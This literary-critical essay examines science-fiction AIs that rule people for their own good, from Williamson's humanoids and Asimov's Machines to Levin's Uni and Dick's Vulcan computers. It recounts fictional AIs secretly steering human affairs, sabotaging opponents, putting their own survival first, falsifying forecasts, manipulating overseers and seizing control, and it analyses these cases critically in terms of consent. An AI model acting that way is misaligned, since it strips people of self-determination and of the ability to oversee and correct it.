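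The humanoids still obey orders that endanger nobody, such as a request to call a doctor. Sledge, who invented them, also gave himself an exemption. They may not enter his home, touch him or interfere with him unless he asks. But when he threatens the Prime Directive, they break down his door and dismantle his equipment, and one tells him that his exemption is "subordinate" to the Directive. He then collapses. Since he no longer threatens the Directive, the exemption applies again, and the humanoid says it can neither help nor hinder him, even though he is dying. The exemption would have let him die, but it never protected his freedom to do anything that mattered. He has to give it up to get treatment, and he wakes with no memory of inventing the humanoids. They say they have removed a brain tumour that was giving him hallucinations.

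### Why Sledge cannot undo his work

Sledge deliberately made the handover impossible to revoke. He designed Central to defend the Prime Directive against human selfishness and fanaticism, and at the time he thought this was its best feature. Forbin's team sealed Colossus inside its mountain for much the same reason. Sledge and Forbin's team worried about what the wrong person might do with the controls, but didn't consider that the designer might need them.

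Sledge also noticed the problem late. He stayed at Central for years, designing power plants and planning how to introduce the humanoids with as little opposition as possible, and assumed that nearly everyone was grateful. He went to look only because of the attempted murder, and found people with nothing to do, living in what he calls a highly efficient jail. He wanted to rewrite the Prime Directive so that people could take risks, make their own choices and live with the consequences. This demand for self-determination is a much better argument than Underhill's. The humanoids overpowered him before he reached the relays and forced him off the planet.

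He went back three times with weapons, and each time patrol ships stopped him. He then published his science on other worlds so that they could defend themselves. But the humanoids considered people who understood it dangerous and especially in need of protection, so they always arrived early on those worlds.

Sledge's last attempt is a device meant to turn the seas of Wing IV into a brief nova and destroy Central. He builds it on Underhill's kitchen table in the garage flat, the one place in Two Rivers that humanoids may not enter. The device fails because Central has a shield against it, which the humanoids developed after examining the screen that had hidden Sledge's would-be killer. They had known about the device and let him finish it because they were short of heavy metals for fuel and his process would give them unlimited power. Sledge had relied on the humanoids' lack of creativity,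 but they could use what creative people invented while trying to destroy them.

Neither man considers what would happen if the device worked. Every humanoid on every inhabited planet would stop at once, leaving people behind doors they couldn't open, with no tools and perhaps no idea how to get food. People by then depend on the humanoids so much that a successful revolt might also be a catastrophe.

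### Hiroshima and a crib

Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), he said that the atomic bomb was on everyone's mind, and that the story grew out of a general feeling that technology developed with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. He had abandoned a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, gravity and radiation that would kill the man, and it struck him how inferior people were to such a machine. He wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive", and this became the story's theme.

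The bomb explains Sledge better than it explains the Underhills. Sledge's first discovery kills people and destroys a planet, and guilt drives him to make a second, which is meant to keep people alive. Williamson traced the emotion in the story to his early childhood, a connection he noticed only long afterwards. He spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was terrified of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and kept him too long in a crib that became, he said, "a psychological prison". He could not hate the people who were protecting him because he loved them. Something of this survives in the humanoids, who sincerely mean to protect people and have no hidden motive to expose.

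McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, and Williamson agreed. The comparison is somewhat weak, because a seat belt law deals with one serious danger and a legislature can repeal it. Williamson did not oppose all restraint, and he told McCaffery that total freedom might be as destructive as total control.

### The novel and its ending

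Williamson returned to the humanoids in a 1948 serial, published as the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949. It takes place about ninety years later on another planet, whose elderly president is no match for them, partly because his trusted military aide is a humanoid in disguise. The humanoids shut down the research of Clay Forester, a physicist working on a secret weapon. When his wife, Ruth, complains of boredom, they give her a drug called euphoride, which leaves her contented and takes away much of her mind.

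Forester joins a band of misfits with psychic powers, including a girl, Jane Carter, who can travel between planets by thought. They try to reach Central and change the Prime Directive, but the humanoids capture them. The humanoids are also building a new brain that will have psychic powers. Forester finds that his own powers won't work for hateful purposes, and the humanoids treat him against his will. He wakes thirty years later, cured of his hostility, and can no longer see why he fought them.

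Forester may have outgrown a mistake, or the humanoids may have done to him what they did to Sledge. The first reading has some support, since Jane is off to another galaxy to choose planets for settlement and people apparently have something to do again. But the leader of the rebels has also become an enthusiast after passing through the humanoids' hands, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if both men had simply changed their minds. Readers see the new world only through Forester, whose judgement the humanoids have altered, so his view can't settle the matter. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of a 1996 reissue, finds the novel more hopeful than the original story.

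Williamson told McCaffery that the idea for the book's ending came from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. Campbell saw none of "With Folded Hands" until it was finished. He liked it and suggested that Williamson look into Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic phenomena at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and half believed them for a few days. Some accounts blame Campbell for the ending and say he wanted psychic powers to defeat the humanoids, but in the published book those powers don't defeat them.

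But he said he had planned the novel as a tragedy. The humanoids would acquire psychic powers and use them to brainwash everyone, and the last scene would show this from the viewpoint of people who thought they were happy. He judged the result "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and recalled about fifty newspaper reviews, no two of which gave the same interpretation of the ending. In 1980 he tried an alternative in a sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*.

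In Williamson's account, Campbell made a suggestion that Williamson had trouble using, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Williamson called Campbell "a remarkably generous and sensitive editor" and criticized his own ending. He was speaking nearly forty years later, after Campbell's death, so he may have forgotten an argument or preferred not to mention it.

### Machines that fail, leave or never let go

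In *Men and Machines*, his anthology reprinting "With Folded Hands", Silverberg (1968) wondered whether cars, telephones and elevators had sapped people's vigour. But he also pointed out that many attacks on the machine age came from writers with electric typewriters and air conditioning. He had a recent example of dependence on machines in the blackout of November 1965, when a technical fault cut off power to thirty million people in the north-eastern United States.

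E. M. Forster had imagined a much longer power cut in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people live underground in separate cells and get food, music, baths and conversation by pressing buttons. They have drifted into this life over generations. A Central Committee still makes announcements, but it has little control over the Machine, which no living person fully understands. Vashti, who gives lectures without leaving her room, is horrified when her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission.

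Later the Machine begins to break down. The music is spoiled and the bath water stinks, and people complain, then get used to it. The repair apparatus also breaks down, and nobody is left who can fix it. When the Machine finally stops, Vashti and Kuno die along with everyone around them. But Kuno has seen people living on the surface, so the human race will survive.

Forster thinks his characters' lives are stunted long before the breakdown. Vashti dislikes being touched and avoids seeing anything for herself. But a reader who mainly remembers the disaster could decide that better maintenance would solve the problem. Williamson rules out that solution, because his humanoids work perfectly and Underhill's life is still intolerable.

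Campbell had written his own story on the subject before he became an editor. In "The Machine", published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, a machine from another world provides for every human need, and people spend their time on games and love affairs. When the machine sees that they are losing the ability to do anything for themselves, it tells them so and leaves the Earth.

Campbell's Machine and the humanoids both mean well, but they define harm differently. The Machine believes that stagnation harms people and that it is the cause, so it leaves. The humanoids notice stagnation only when it makes someone unhappy, and then they treat the person rather than the stagnation. The Machine is much more likeable, but its departure is also paternalistic, because it decides what is good for people without their agreement. People have forgotten how to feed themselves and many die, so the departure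 hardly gives them self-determination at first. In Campbell's sequels, their descendants are so helpless that aliens easily enslave them, and it takes generations and a revolt to free them.

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, gives a protective machine almost unlimited power. A programmer called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect to keep people from harm. It discovers how to alter matter directly, heals the sick, and soon remakes the universe so that nobody can die. No one asked for this, including Lawrence, who finds he can't control the machine.

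Prime Intellect can reverse every injury, so it doesn't need to forbid risky activities such as skating. It lets people do almost anything they like and grants nearly every wish. This removes most of the conflict between obeying people and protecting them, and the only important request it refuses is to die for good. Caroline was very old and close to death when the change came. She now has a young body and is known for arranging gruesome deaths for herself, from which Prime Intellect always brings her back. She has the freedom to take risks that Sledge wanted people to have, but without the consequences, and she finds it worthless.

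Many of the others seem to enjoy themselves, and it is hard to see why Caroline's boredom should outweigh their lives. She and Lawrence nevertheless convince Prime Intellect that its protection has harmed people, and its world collapses. The two wake on a wild Earth where, as far as they can tell, they are the only people left.

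## Asimov's Machines and Multivac: hidden rule and open rule

Williamson's humanoids usually tell people what they are going to do to them. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published in the same magazine in June 1950, the machines that run the world economy seem to be steering people without telling anyone. Asimov reversed this a quarter of a century later in "The Life and Times of Multivac", where a computer judges people in public and lets them complain as much as they like.

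### The laws of robotics

Asimov's robots all obey the same three laws. The First Law, which outranks the other two, says that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second says that it must obey human orders unless obeying would cause such harm. The third says that it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

"Runaround" (1942), where Asimov first set out the laws, shows how their ranking works. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium. They give the order casually, and something near the selenium could damage the robot, so it gets stuck between obeying and protecting itself. It neither finishes the job nor comes back. One engineer then deliberately walks into danger. Speedy has to save him regardless of its orders, and this breaks the deadlock.

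Jung explains in *Our AI Overlord* that Asimov was tired of what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the habit of writing about robots that turn on their makers for no good reason. In Jung's account, the laws of robotics keep people in control and the robot remains a tool. This is right about "Runaround" but fits "The Evitable Conflict" poorly, because the machines in that story obey the laws and people still lose control.

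### Small errors in a perfect economy

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when four enormous Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. According to the website Asimov Reviews, people handed over the economy because it had proved too difficult for them to manage. In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) describes the result as a world that no longer has war, unemployment or famine. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, says people follow the Machines' directions because they know it is the wisest course, not because anyone forces them.

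The Machines cannot enforce their directions, so the handover looks reversible. Lincoln Ngoma, who heads the tropical region, calls his Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without if they had to. His counterpart in Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin, more candidly admits that his job is largely a sinecure.

Some small faults worry Byerley. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is falling behind, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. Ching puts the past year's waste in his region at less than a tenth of one percent of turnover, up from about a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. None of this would trouble an ordinary economy, but the Machines should never make mistakes, and Byerley fears that if people lose faith in them, the wars will come back.

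Nobody can inspect the Machines to find the fault. Mathematicians built a brain to help them design a better brain, and repeated this through ten stages, so no human understands the final product. Byerley has someone ask a Machine why its steel figures were wrong, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then wonders whether false data could be to blame, but Hiram Mackenzie, who heads the northern region, tells him that a Machine would reject any figure that clashed with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa.

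Byerley notices that people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful northerners who hate taking instructions from a Machine. He concludes that they are ignoring its directions in order to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make applicants for those posts swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this means giving up some civil liberties.

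### From each human being to humanity

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors. A Machine learns which executives tend to disobey, and by how much, so it can adjust its answers in advance so that their disobedience produces the right result. Calvin thinks the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to remove their opponents from positions where they could do damage.

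She reaches this conclusion by changing the First Law. Because the Machines work for everybody rather than for one owner, she argues, the law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction ..." In her reasoning, economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore put their own survival first for everyone's sake, whereas an ordinary robot puts its survival last. They do this even though nobody has told them that they matter more than the people they serve.

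Their opponents seem to get off lightly. Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant fails because the Machine lets a more efficient one open in the same city without warning him. He takes a lower-paid job at the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal, leaves his post after a cave-in that, as far as Ngoma remembers, killed nobody. Villafranca insists he followed the Machine's figures, and that it gave different ones when his superiors checked. Ngoma takes this for an excuse. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and the Machine arranged the cave-in and let him take the blame.

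Calvin may be wrong. She calls her theory a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and Byerley's theory would also explain why members of the Society keep failing. Vrasayana's case supports her theory better, because he doesn't seem to have ignored any instruction; the Machine never gave him the one he needed. But a faulty Machine might also have failed to warn him. Calvin and Byerley both dismiss this possibility because a research director tells them that the Machines cannot err and that no human can check them. Once Calvin accepts that, she can read every mistake as a sign of a plan, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against her theory.

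Her new law also changes more than she admits. She assures Byerley that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number, but the law as she words it contains no such limit. The original First Law protects Villafranca even if other people would gain by his ruin. Hers mentions only humanity, so his safety depends on how the sum comes out. (The humanoids would never have let him near a canal.)

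### Calvin's approval and Byerley's alarm

Calvin thinks the Machines hide what they are doing because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, and unhappiness is a kind of harm. People might also resist changes that were good for them. She suggests the best future could be a farming society with fewer people, one enormous city, a caste system, or complete anarchy, but only the Machines know which, and they are moving everyone toward it.

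Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers. She says people have always been at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood, and now at least the Machines understand them. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, because she believes every future conflict can be avoided.

She has a point about the past. A farmer who lost his land in the Great Depression had little say in it. But a depression isn't a plan for how he should live, and people could study it and vote for laws that might soften the next one. They were often bad at this, but they could learn. The Machines, by contrast, adjust for whatever people do and remove anyone who might interfere.

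Calvin's willingness to accept a caste system is also worrying. She would apparently approve of any future the Machines chose, because she no longer thinks people can have a useful opinion about what a good future would be. That leaves nobody to check the results that are supposed to justify the Machines' rule. The Machines decide both what is good for people and how much to tell them about it.

Byerley's alarm is a little odd, since he may be a robot himself. In "Evidence", an earlier story in the same book, an opponent accuses him of being one while he is running for mayor. Byerley's men quietly spread the idea that he can't hit anyone. During his speech to a hostile crowd, a heckler dares him to throw a punch, and Byerley knocks the man down. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and he wins the election.

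In private, Calvin points out to Byerley that a robot may hit a man if the man is another robot. She doesn't mind that Byerley may be one. She says a robot would make the best possible ruler because it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. It would leave office after a decent term, since people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them. When Byerley decides to die, he has himself atomised, so nobody can prove what he was. Calvin's interviewer is shocked, and she asks him what difference it would make if Byerley had been a robot.

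### What concealment does to consent

Whether an AI rules openly or in secret affects whether anyone agreed to its rule. Byerley's voters chose him believing he was human, and he had worked hard to convince them of it.

People can consent to having information withheld from them. A patient in a drug trial, for example, agrees not to be told which pill she is taking until the trial is over. She knows roughly what is being kept from her and for how long, and she can drop out. The people of 2052 agreed only to take the Machines' advice about the economy. If Calvin is right, the Machines are now governing them, and they can't opt out because they don't know it is happening.

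The secrecy also causes practical harm. Byerley nearly bans a lawful organisation and imposes a political test on half the professional class because he misunderstands what is happening. Calvin predicts that he would be blocked at every turn, but he would never have considered these measures if the Machines had explained the steel figures. The members of the Society, who have a reputation as harmless crackpots, are losing their jobs partly because they are right that the Machines are destroying human initiative.

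Five years later Calvin tells her interviewer the whole story, and the Machines do nothing to prevent it. This makes it harder to defend their secrecy by saying that people are happy and the truth would spoil that. Perhaps the truth is less harmful than she supposed, or perhaps the Machines don't expect anybody to believe her.

### An election with one voter

In "Franchise" (1955), set in November 2008, a computer called Multivac, half a mile long and three storeys high, openly decides American elections. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), Multivac already has most of the economic and political data it needs, but it can't measure some aspects of the national mood. So it picks one representative person and has him questioned. That year it picks Norman Muller, who answers questions for three hours about the price of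 eggs, how often he mows his lawn, his favourite colour and what he pays for petrol, according to the University of Sydney's *'Franchise' (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025). Multivac adds his answers to its own data and names the winner.

The University of Sydney describes Muller as the only person who votes, while Marginal Revolution says that nobody needs to vote. The second description seems more accurate, since the questions Muller answers are about eggs and lawns rather than the candidates. There are still campaigns and a human still wins, so Multivac has replaced the electorate but doesn't govern the country.

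Asimov Reviews traces the idea to the 1950s, when computers were starting to forecast election results from a small number of votes. *The Forward*'s essay *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* compares Muller to the truly undecided voter whom American journalists look for before every election. The comparison is a bit loose, because an undecided voter matters only when millions of other people are voting too.

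Even if Multivac always names the candidate who would have won a normal election, it doesn't replace everything an election does. In a normal election, voters can change their minds on the last day and prove the forecasts wrong, and anyone who doubts the result can demand a recount. Americans under Multivac can do neither, and since nobody else votes, there is no count to compare with its answer.

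### The end of Multivac

Asimov gave the name Multivac to computers in several stories, with different amounts of power. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac secretly arranges its own destruction, but the plan fails because it can't lie when officials question it. Unlike the Machine that refused to discuss steel, it answers when someone finally asks what it wants, and says it wants to die.

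In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (Asimov, 1975), the computer Multivac rules the world. The *New York Times* commissioned the story, and Asimov introduces it as a way to discuss man and machine without the emotional side issues of the day. Great catastrophes have killed nearly everyone. Computers saved the survivors, directed the recovery, and improved themselves until they merged into Multivac. Five million people now live in perfect comfort while robots do the work. Asimov mentions no vote or treaty, and the survivors were probably in no position to arrange either.

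Multivac's rule is mild. People may live as they like unless Multivac thinks their choice will reduce human happiness, though they need permission to have children or take up a life's work. When Simon Hines tries to smash one of its outlets, Multivac puts him on trial in front of the whole world and takes away his work permits for two years. The chief witness, Ronald Bakst, reflects that a human court would have convicted Hines faster and less fairly, and punished him more crudely.

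Bakst loses his friends because of his testimony. Noreen, his companion of five years, comes to see him on behalf of the Congress, a self-appointed group of fourteen people who oppose Multivac. He reminds her that people now live long, secure and happy lives. "We live worthlessly now," she says. In the version that *Creative Computing* reprinted in 1976, she thinks people needed Multivac to survive, but that they could now direct the robots, farms and mines themselves, not very well at first but better with practice. She thinks that if they never try, they will grow too soft to live. She also points out that people may choose their own work only as long as it is unimportant. Bakst, for instance, invents mathematical games.

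Bakst agrees with her but can't safely say so. He had left the Congress because it could only talk, and Multivac punishes only acts and lets people say anything, since talk doesn't threaten it. He has spent years winning Multivac's trust, which is partly why he gave evidence against Hines. He has also learned from one of his games that any network like Multivac must have at least one weak point, where a single break will overload the rest until it all fails.

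Bakst asks Multivac to help him work out how to breed a more contented humanity. The Congress is appalled and accuses him of designing people who will accept slavery. Multivac takes on the problem because, by its own ethics, nothing may stand in the way of human happiness, and nothing would make people happier than accepting Multivac. It had already been wondering why so many people didn't accept it. The calculation is so large that Multivac neglects almost everything else, and Bakst walks to its weak point in Denver and disconnects a joint.

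This plan depended on Multivac ruling openly. Bakst knew that Multivac governed him and what it was trying to achieve, and he could request an interview with it. Villafranca could hardly have plotted like this against a Machine that, as far as anyone knew, only checked his calculations.

The robots in the distance keep working, but Multivac is dead and nobody can rebuild it. The fourteen members of the Congress, watching from elsewhere, stare at Bakst without a word. He tells them that they have talked of freedom and now have it. They still don't answer, and the story ends with him asking, "Isn't that what you want?"

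The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the story as a satire that questions whether such a rebellion is desirable or necessary, and notes that Asimov had consistently favoured the idea of a machine-run society. The silence supports this reading, since it was easy for the Congress to demand freedom while there was no chance of getting it. But the story ends moments after the shutdown, when people may just be stunned. Nobody has yet tried to run the farms, so Noreen could still be right.

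The silence is more awkward for Bakst, who announces that he has "given us our freedom". He hasn't asked any of the five million people he has freed, and he deceived even the fourteen who agreed with him. He had a good excuse, because a warning might have reached Multivac, but people have still recovered their self-determination through a decision they had no part in.

### Secret rulers, kind and unkind

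Two novels published soon afterwards return to hidden rule. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), the American government rebuilds an astronaut's body so that he can live on Mars. The world's computers have secretly become conscious and falsified the forecasts that made the project seem urgent, because they want a second planet in case of nuclear war. In Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977), a famous television reporter secretly manages the world's affairs with Domino, a computer intelligence that can access other people's networks. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Pohl presents the computers' takeover as not necessarily bad, and Budrys suggests that such a dictatorship might be benevolent.

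That cautious praise comes from people who know what the hidden rulers are doing, because Pohl and Budrys tell their readers. The characters being ruled don't know, so they can't decide whether they approve. The president in *Man Plus* presumably thinks the decision to go to Mars is his own, but the computers have chosen the facts he bases it on, which makes it a good example of Ascher's "last obvious step". *Michaelmas* has a further problem, because its reporter is mortal and voters who have never heard of his hidden role can't choose his successor.

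The film *I, Robot* (2004) presents a much darker view. Jung recounts that its script, originally called *Hardwired*, had little to do with Asimov until the studio acquired the rights to his stories. Asimov's Calvin is cold and logical, and shoots a robot in the head for having a dream, whereas the film makes her a young woman who gets upset when people shoot robots.

But the film does borrow the central argument of "The Evitable Conflict". VIKI, the computer that controls a robot manufacturer's products, concludes that people can't be trusted with their own survival because they keep fighting wars and poisoning the Earth. It decides that, to protect humanity, some people must die and the rest must give up some freedom. It sends the new household robots to confine people to their homes and attack anyone who resists.

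This is the inference that Asimov's Calvin found wonderful, but without her assurance that a Machine would harm people only minimally. Her version of the law never contained that limit, so the film is a reasonable criticism of her as well as a Hollywood simplification. The film also makes VIKI easy to oppose, because most people would object to robots beating up their neighbours. They might hesitate to get rid of a machine that had ended war and caused a few company directors to lose their jobs.

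Asimov invented the laws to get away from stories about robots attacking their makers, but the film uses the laws to tell that kind of story. Sonny, a robot that can choose to ignore the laws, comes closest to answering VIKI. He admits that the plan is logical but says it seems too heartless.

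## This Perfect Day and Vulcan's Hammer: the people behind the ruling computer

In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), everyone believes that a computer called UniComp runs the world, but a small group of people living underneath it secretly controls it. Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which began in 2012, also hide people behind a machine that the public thinks is impartial. *Man Plus* reverses the arrangement, with computers secretly directing people who think they are in charge.

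### What Uni decides

*This Perfect Day* opens in the year 141 of the Unification, when the world has one government and its supercomputers have merged into a single machine under the Swiss Alps. The machine, called UniComp or Uni, chooses each person's job and spouse and decides whether the couple may have children. It also chooses the continent they live on, according to *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website. People wear bracelets that they touch to scanners at doorways, and Uni decides whether they may go through.

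In *This Perfect Day*, people call themselves members of one Family. They share eight first names, eat identical cakes and treat "fight" and "hate" as obscenities. There is no war or hunger. Each member has an adviser, part therapist and part parole officer. Members confess weekly and are expected to report other people's faults as well as their own.

Li RM35M4419's grandfather calls him Chip and teaches him to imagine which job he would pick if he could. Chip's adviser tells him that picking is selfish. Uni, the ruling computer, makes him a genetic taxonomist, so he spends his working life helping to make people more alike. According to Mises Wire, the thought of tricking Uni seems sick to him because Uni has given him food, clothes and an education, and even permitted his conception. But this is a poor reason for gratitude, because Uni has also made sure that nobody else could provide any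 of these things.

Mises Daily's *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day* doubts that a planned economy could feed the world for over a century with no market prices anywhere to copy. The objection matters because good results are the best argument for Uni, and Levin argues against Uni even while granting that it achieves them.

### Consent that comes from a drug

Every member gets a monthly treatment containing vaccines, contraceptives and a drug that reduces aggression and limits sex to about once a week, with tranquillisers for anyone who seems to need them. Nearly everyone is content. If Uni held a referendum on its own rule, it would probably win by a huge margin, but the result would be worthless as evidence because Uni controls how the voters feel.

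Drugs don't always make a person's opinion worthless. A woman who takes antidepressants and says she feels better may be right. But she agreed to take them, and can stop for a while to see what she thinks without them. The members of the Family never agreed to their treatments and can't stop them.

A secret group of nonconformists teaches Chip to deceive the medical staff into lowering his drug dose, and he begins to feel much stronger emotions. His adviser finds out, and the doctors' treatment makes him docile again. Some years later an earthquake delays his next treatment, and he remembers what he used to want. He then avoids the drugs altogether by shielding his arm from the nozzle that delivers them, and becomes fully alert for the first time in his life. His opinion of Uni changes each time his dose does, although the Family stays much the same.

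Uni treats everybody in advance, whereas Williamson's humanoids wait until someone is unhappy. Uni therefore gets far fewer complaints, and the mainland has almost no untreated people whose opinions anyone could compare with everyone else's.

Chip himself uses this reasoning dangerously. He kidnaps Lilac, a woman from the old group, while she is still under full treatment. She fights him, but he ignores her resistance because he blames it on the drugs. As they wear off, she remembers her old wishes and goes with him willingly, which seems to prove him right. But he also rapes her. Because he has decided that her refusals don't count, she can't stop him by refusing. Even if her drugged consent to Uni was worthless, Chip had no right to consent on her behalf.

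Grossberg (2020), in *The rise of the Therapeutic State*, compares the Family to a danger that the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz described, a state that forces medicine on people "for their own good". This paternalism fits the tranquillisers well, but not the fatal overdose that members receive in their monthly treatment at about sixty-two. Members believe that people naturally die at that age. According to Mises Daily, they are killed because older people cost the Family more than they contribute, so the killing is for everyone else's good.

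### The islands

Before his first capture, Chip studies old maps in a museum with Lilac and finds islands that are missing from modern maps. He suspects that people who resisted treatment have escaped there. King, the leader of their group, calls this nonsense, although he already knows it is true. He tells Chip, "This is Uni's world," and thinks a pipe of tobacco and some extra sex are all the freedom they can hope for.

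After the kidnapping, Chip and Lilac find an abandoned boat on a beach and sail to Majorca, which its rulers have renamed Liberty. People there choose their own work and live as long as they can. But a military dictator governs the island, and the natives keep immigrants poor and call them "steelies" after their bracelets.

Chip, who thought he was running away, gradually realises that the boat was provided deliberately. Uni helps its most stubborn opponents to escape, as long as they end up somewhere like Majorca, where they can't influence anyone on the mainland. Kirkus Reviews, which found the novel as lifeless as the world it describes, accurately calls Majorca one of the places where incurables "are sent".

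TV Tropes' page on *This Perfect Day* argues that nobody could solve the problems of the Family without creating those of the islands, or the other way round. The novel does make freedom look hard. But Majorca isn't a fair test of self-government, because Uni's controllers, who oppose it, set the island aside for troublemakers and cut it off from the rest of the world.

### Who programs the computer

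Chip recruits a team to blow up Uni's refrigeration system. As they reach the computer, one of them, Dover, pulls a gun and leads the others to a luxurious city beneath it. He has been working for the people who live there, who call themselves programmers. They wear silk, eat well and have no fixed date of death. Their leader is Wei Li Chun, a founder of the Unification whom everyone believes dead. Children on the surface bounce balls to a rhyme about the founders with the line "All but Wei were sacrificed", which turns out to be literally true.

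Wei survives by having surgeons move his head onto one young body after another. The Family's breeding programme has made people so alike that their bodies no longer reject transplants. Members see this uniformity as brotherhood, but it also lets Wei keep replacing his body.

Mises Daily says that the programmers make the rules for everyone else. Their title suggests the same, but Wei keeps the programming to himself and gives the others administrative work. They share his luxuries but don't really share his power, so he governs the world almost alone.

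It is easy to keep blaming the machine even after learning that people program Uni. Mises Daily explains the programmers' role but still writes that Uni decided when people should die. *This Perfect Day (Book)* describes a single supercomputer dictating everything, though this may be to avoid spoiling the ending. If Wei writes the program, he is responsible for the deaths Uni carries out.

The discovery changes what the original handover meant. Suppose the residents of a block of flats agree to draw lots for parking spaces. The losers accept the result because nobody chose it. If they later learn that the caretaker has been choosing which slips to draw, they won't feel bound by the result, even if he chose fairly, because they never agreed to let him decide. A treaty united the world under a computer's control, and Wei used it to put the world under his own. Whatever legitimacy Uni got from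 the treaty doesn't pass to him, and Uni's mandate doesn't restrain him because he can rewrite it whenever he likes.

The programmers leave routes open for rebels as a test, because anyone who gets as far as Uni must be determined and clever, and they invite those who succeed to join them. The islanders know only that nobody who set out to destroy Uni has ever come back. Each attack therefore strengthens the regime and deprives the resistance of its best people.

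But the scheme is flawed, because to discover talented rebels Wei has to let people carrying explosives come very close to his computer. He relies on infiltrators like Dover to stop them, and on a comfortable life to win them over afterwards. Chip pretends to be won over, and lets surgeons replace his one green eye with a brown one so Wei will trust him. Nine months later, when the next group of rebels arrives, he takes their explosives and destroys Uni. Wei tells Chip that there is "joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one", and then dies in the struggle.

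Chip decides that everything else Wei said was rationalization and self-deception. Wei's confession is a good reason to distrust him, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with a Uni that governed by itself, which might have given people the same drugs for kinder reasons. Chip's better objections are that he wants to choose his own work and feel his own emotions. He wanted both long before he had heard of the programmers, and he could raise the same objections to any ruler, human or mechanical.

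Raico (1975), in *Levin, “This Perfect Day”*, a review for libertarian readers, praised the novel for predicting a world state "run by a self-appointed elite" that considers itself benevolent. The programmers fit that description, but replacing them with better people would not have solved the whole problem. Chip would still have been deciding for everyone else, and after Wei he had good reason not to trust anybody with the job of programming the computer.

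Levin ends the book with Chip in a helicopter on his way back to Majorca. As in Asimov's "The Life and Times of Multivac", the story stops before anyone has to live with the loss of the computer. Millions of people who have never chosen anything are about to miss a treatment, and the colonies on Mars and Venus still have computers of their own.

### Deciding what Vulcan 3 may know

Dick published *Vulcan's Hammer* as a magazine novella in 1956 and expanded it into a paperback four years later. It explains better than Levin's novel how officials can share a machine's power while appearing to obey it, but its reputation is low. Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick* quotes the critic David Pringle, who called it a "very minor work", and Sutin, who ranked it among Dick's two worst science fiction novels.

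In *Vulcan's Hammer*, governments agree after a third world war to accept the decisions of a computer. Its mandate is to keep order throughout the world and prevent further wars, according to Fable's *Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer*. By 2029 an organisation called Unity carries out the decisions of the latest model, Vulcan 3, and controls people from their schooldays on. A movement called the Healers wants to overthrow it.

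Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, has kept all information about the Healers from Vulcan 3. He is following advice from Vulcan 2, the previous model, which warns him that Vulcan 3 would order a mass execution. Dill is probably saving a great many lives. But Vulcan 3 can't make policy on a rebellion it doesn't know about, so Dill has settled Unity's most important question himself, while his colleagues still think they are waiting for an impartial computer to decide it.

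This reverses the roles in Ascher's "last obvious step," because a human selects the facts and the computer decides. Dill can influence Vulcan 3's decisions by leaving facts out, even if he doesn't understand how it reasons and can't change its program.

Asimov's Machines could supposedly spot a false figure, but Vulcan 3 goes further and eventually notices that information is missing. It has secretly been making flying weapons, and it begins to see the people who withhold information from it as a threat.

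At an emergency meeting in Geneva, Dill faces an indictment for treason because he withheld data from Vulcan 3. The charge has some basis, since governments had agreed to obey a computer that knew the facts, and he had secretly replaced this arrangement with another. In Dill's defence, honesty might have caused a massacre. He could hardly have shared the decision with the other directors either, since some turned out to be loyal to Vulcan 3 and could have told it everything.

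Dill dies in a fight that breaks out. The directors split, and some join the Healers. William Barris, the director for North America, escapes to New York, where he plans an attack with Father Fields, the Healers' leader. They destroy Vulcan 3, and Unity's rule ends.

Fantasy Literature names Fields as the creator of the Healers, but the idea came from Vulcan 2, which feared that Vulcan 3 would make it obsolete and wanted a movement to overthrow it. When Vulcan 2 advised Dill to hide the rebellion, it was hiding something it had started. The advice may still have been sound, but Vulcan 2 had a strong interest in the outcome. *Vulcan's Hammer*, an entry on a website about Dick's books, describes administrators who find out how little they understand the power they serve. Dill is the best example, because he thinks he is managing Vulcan 3 and doesn't see that Vulcan 2 is manipulating him.

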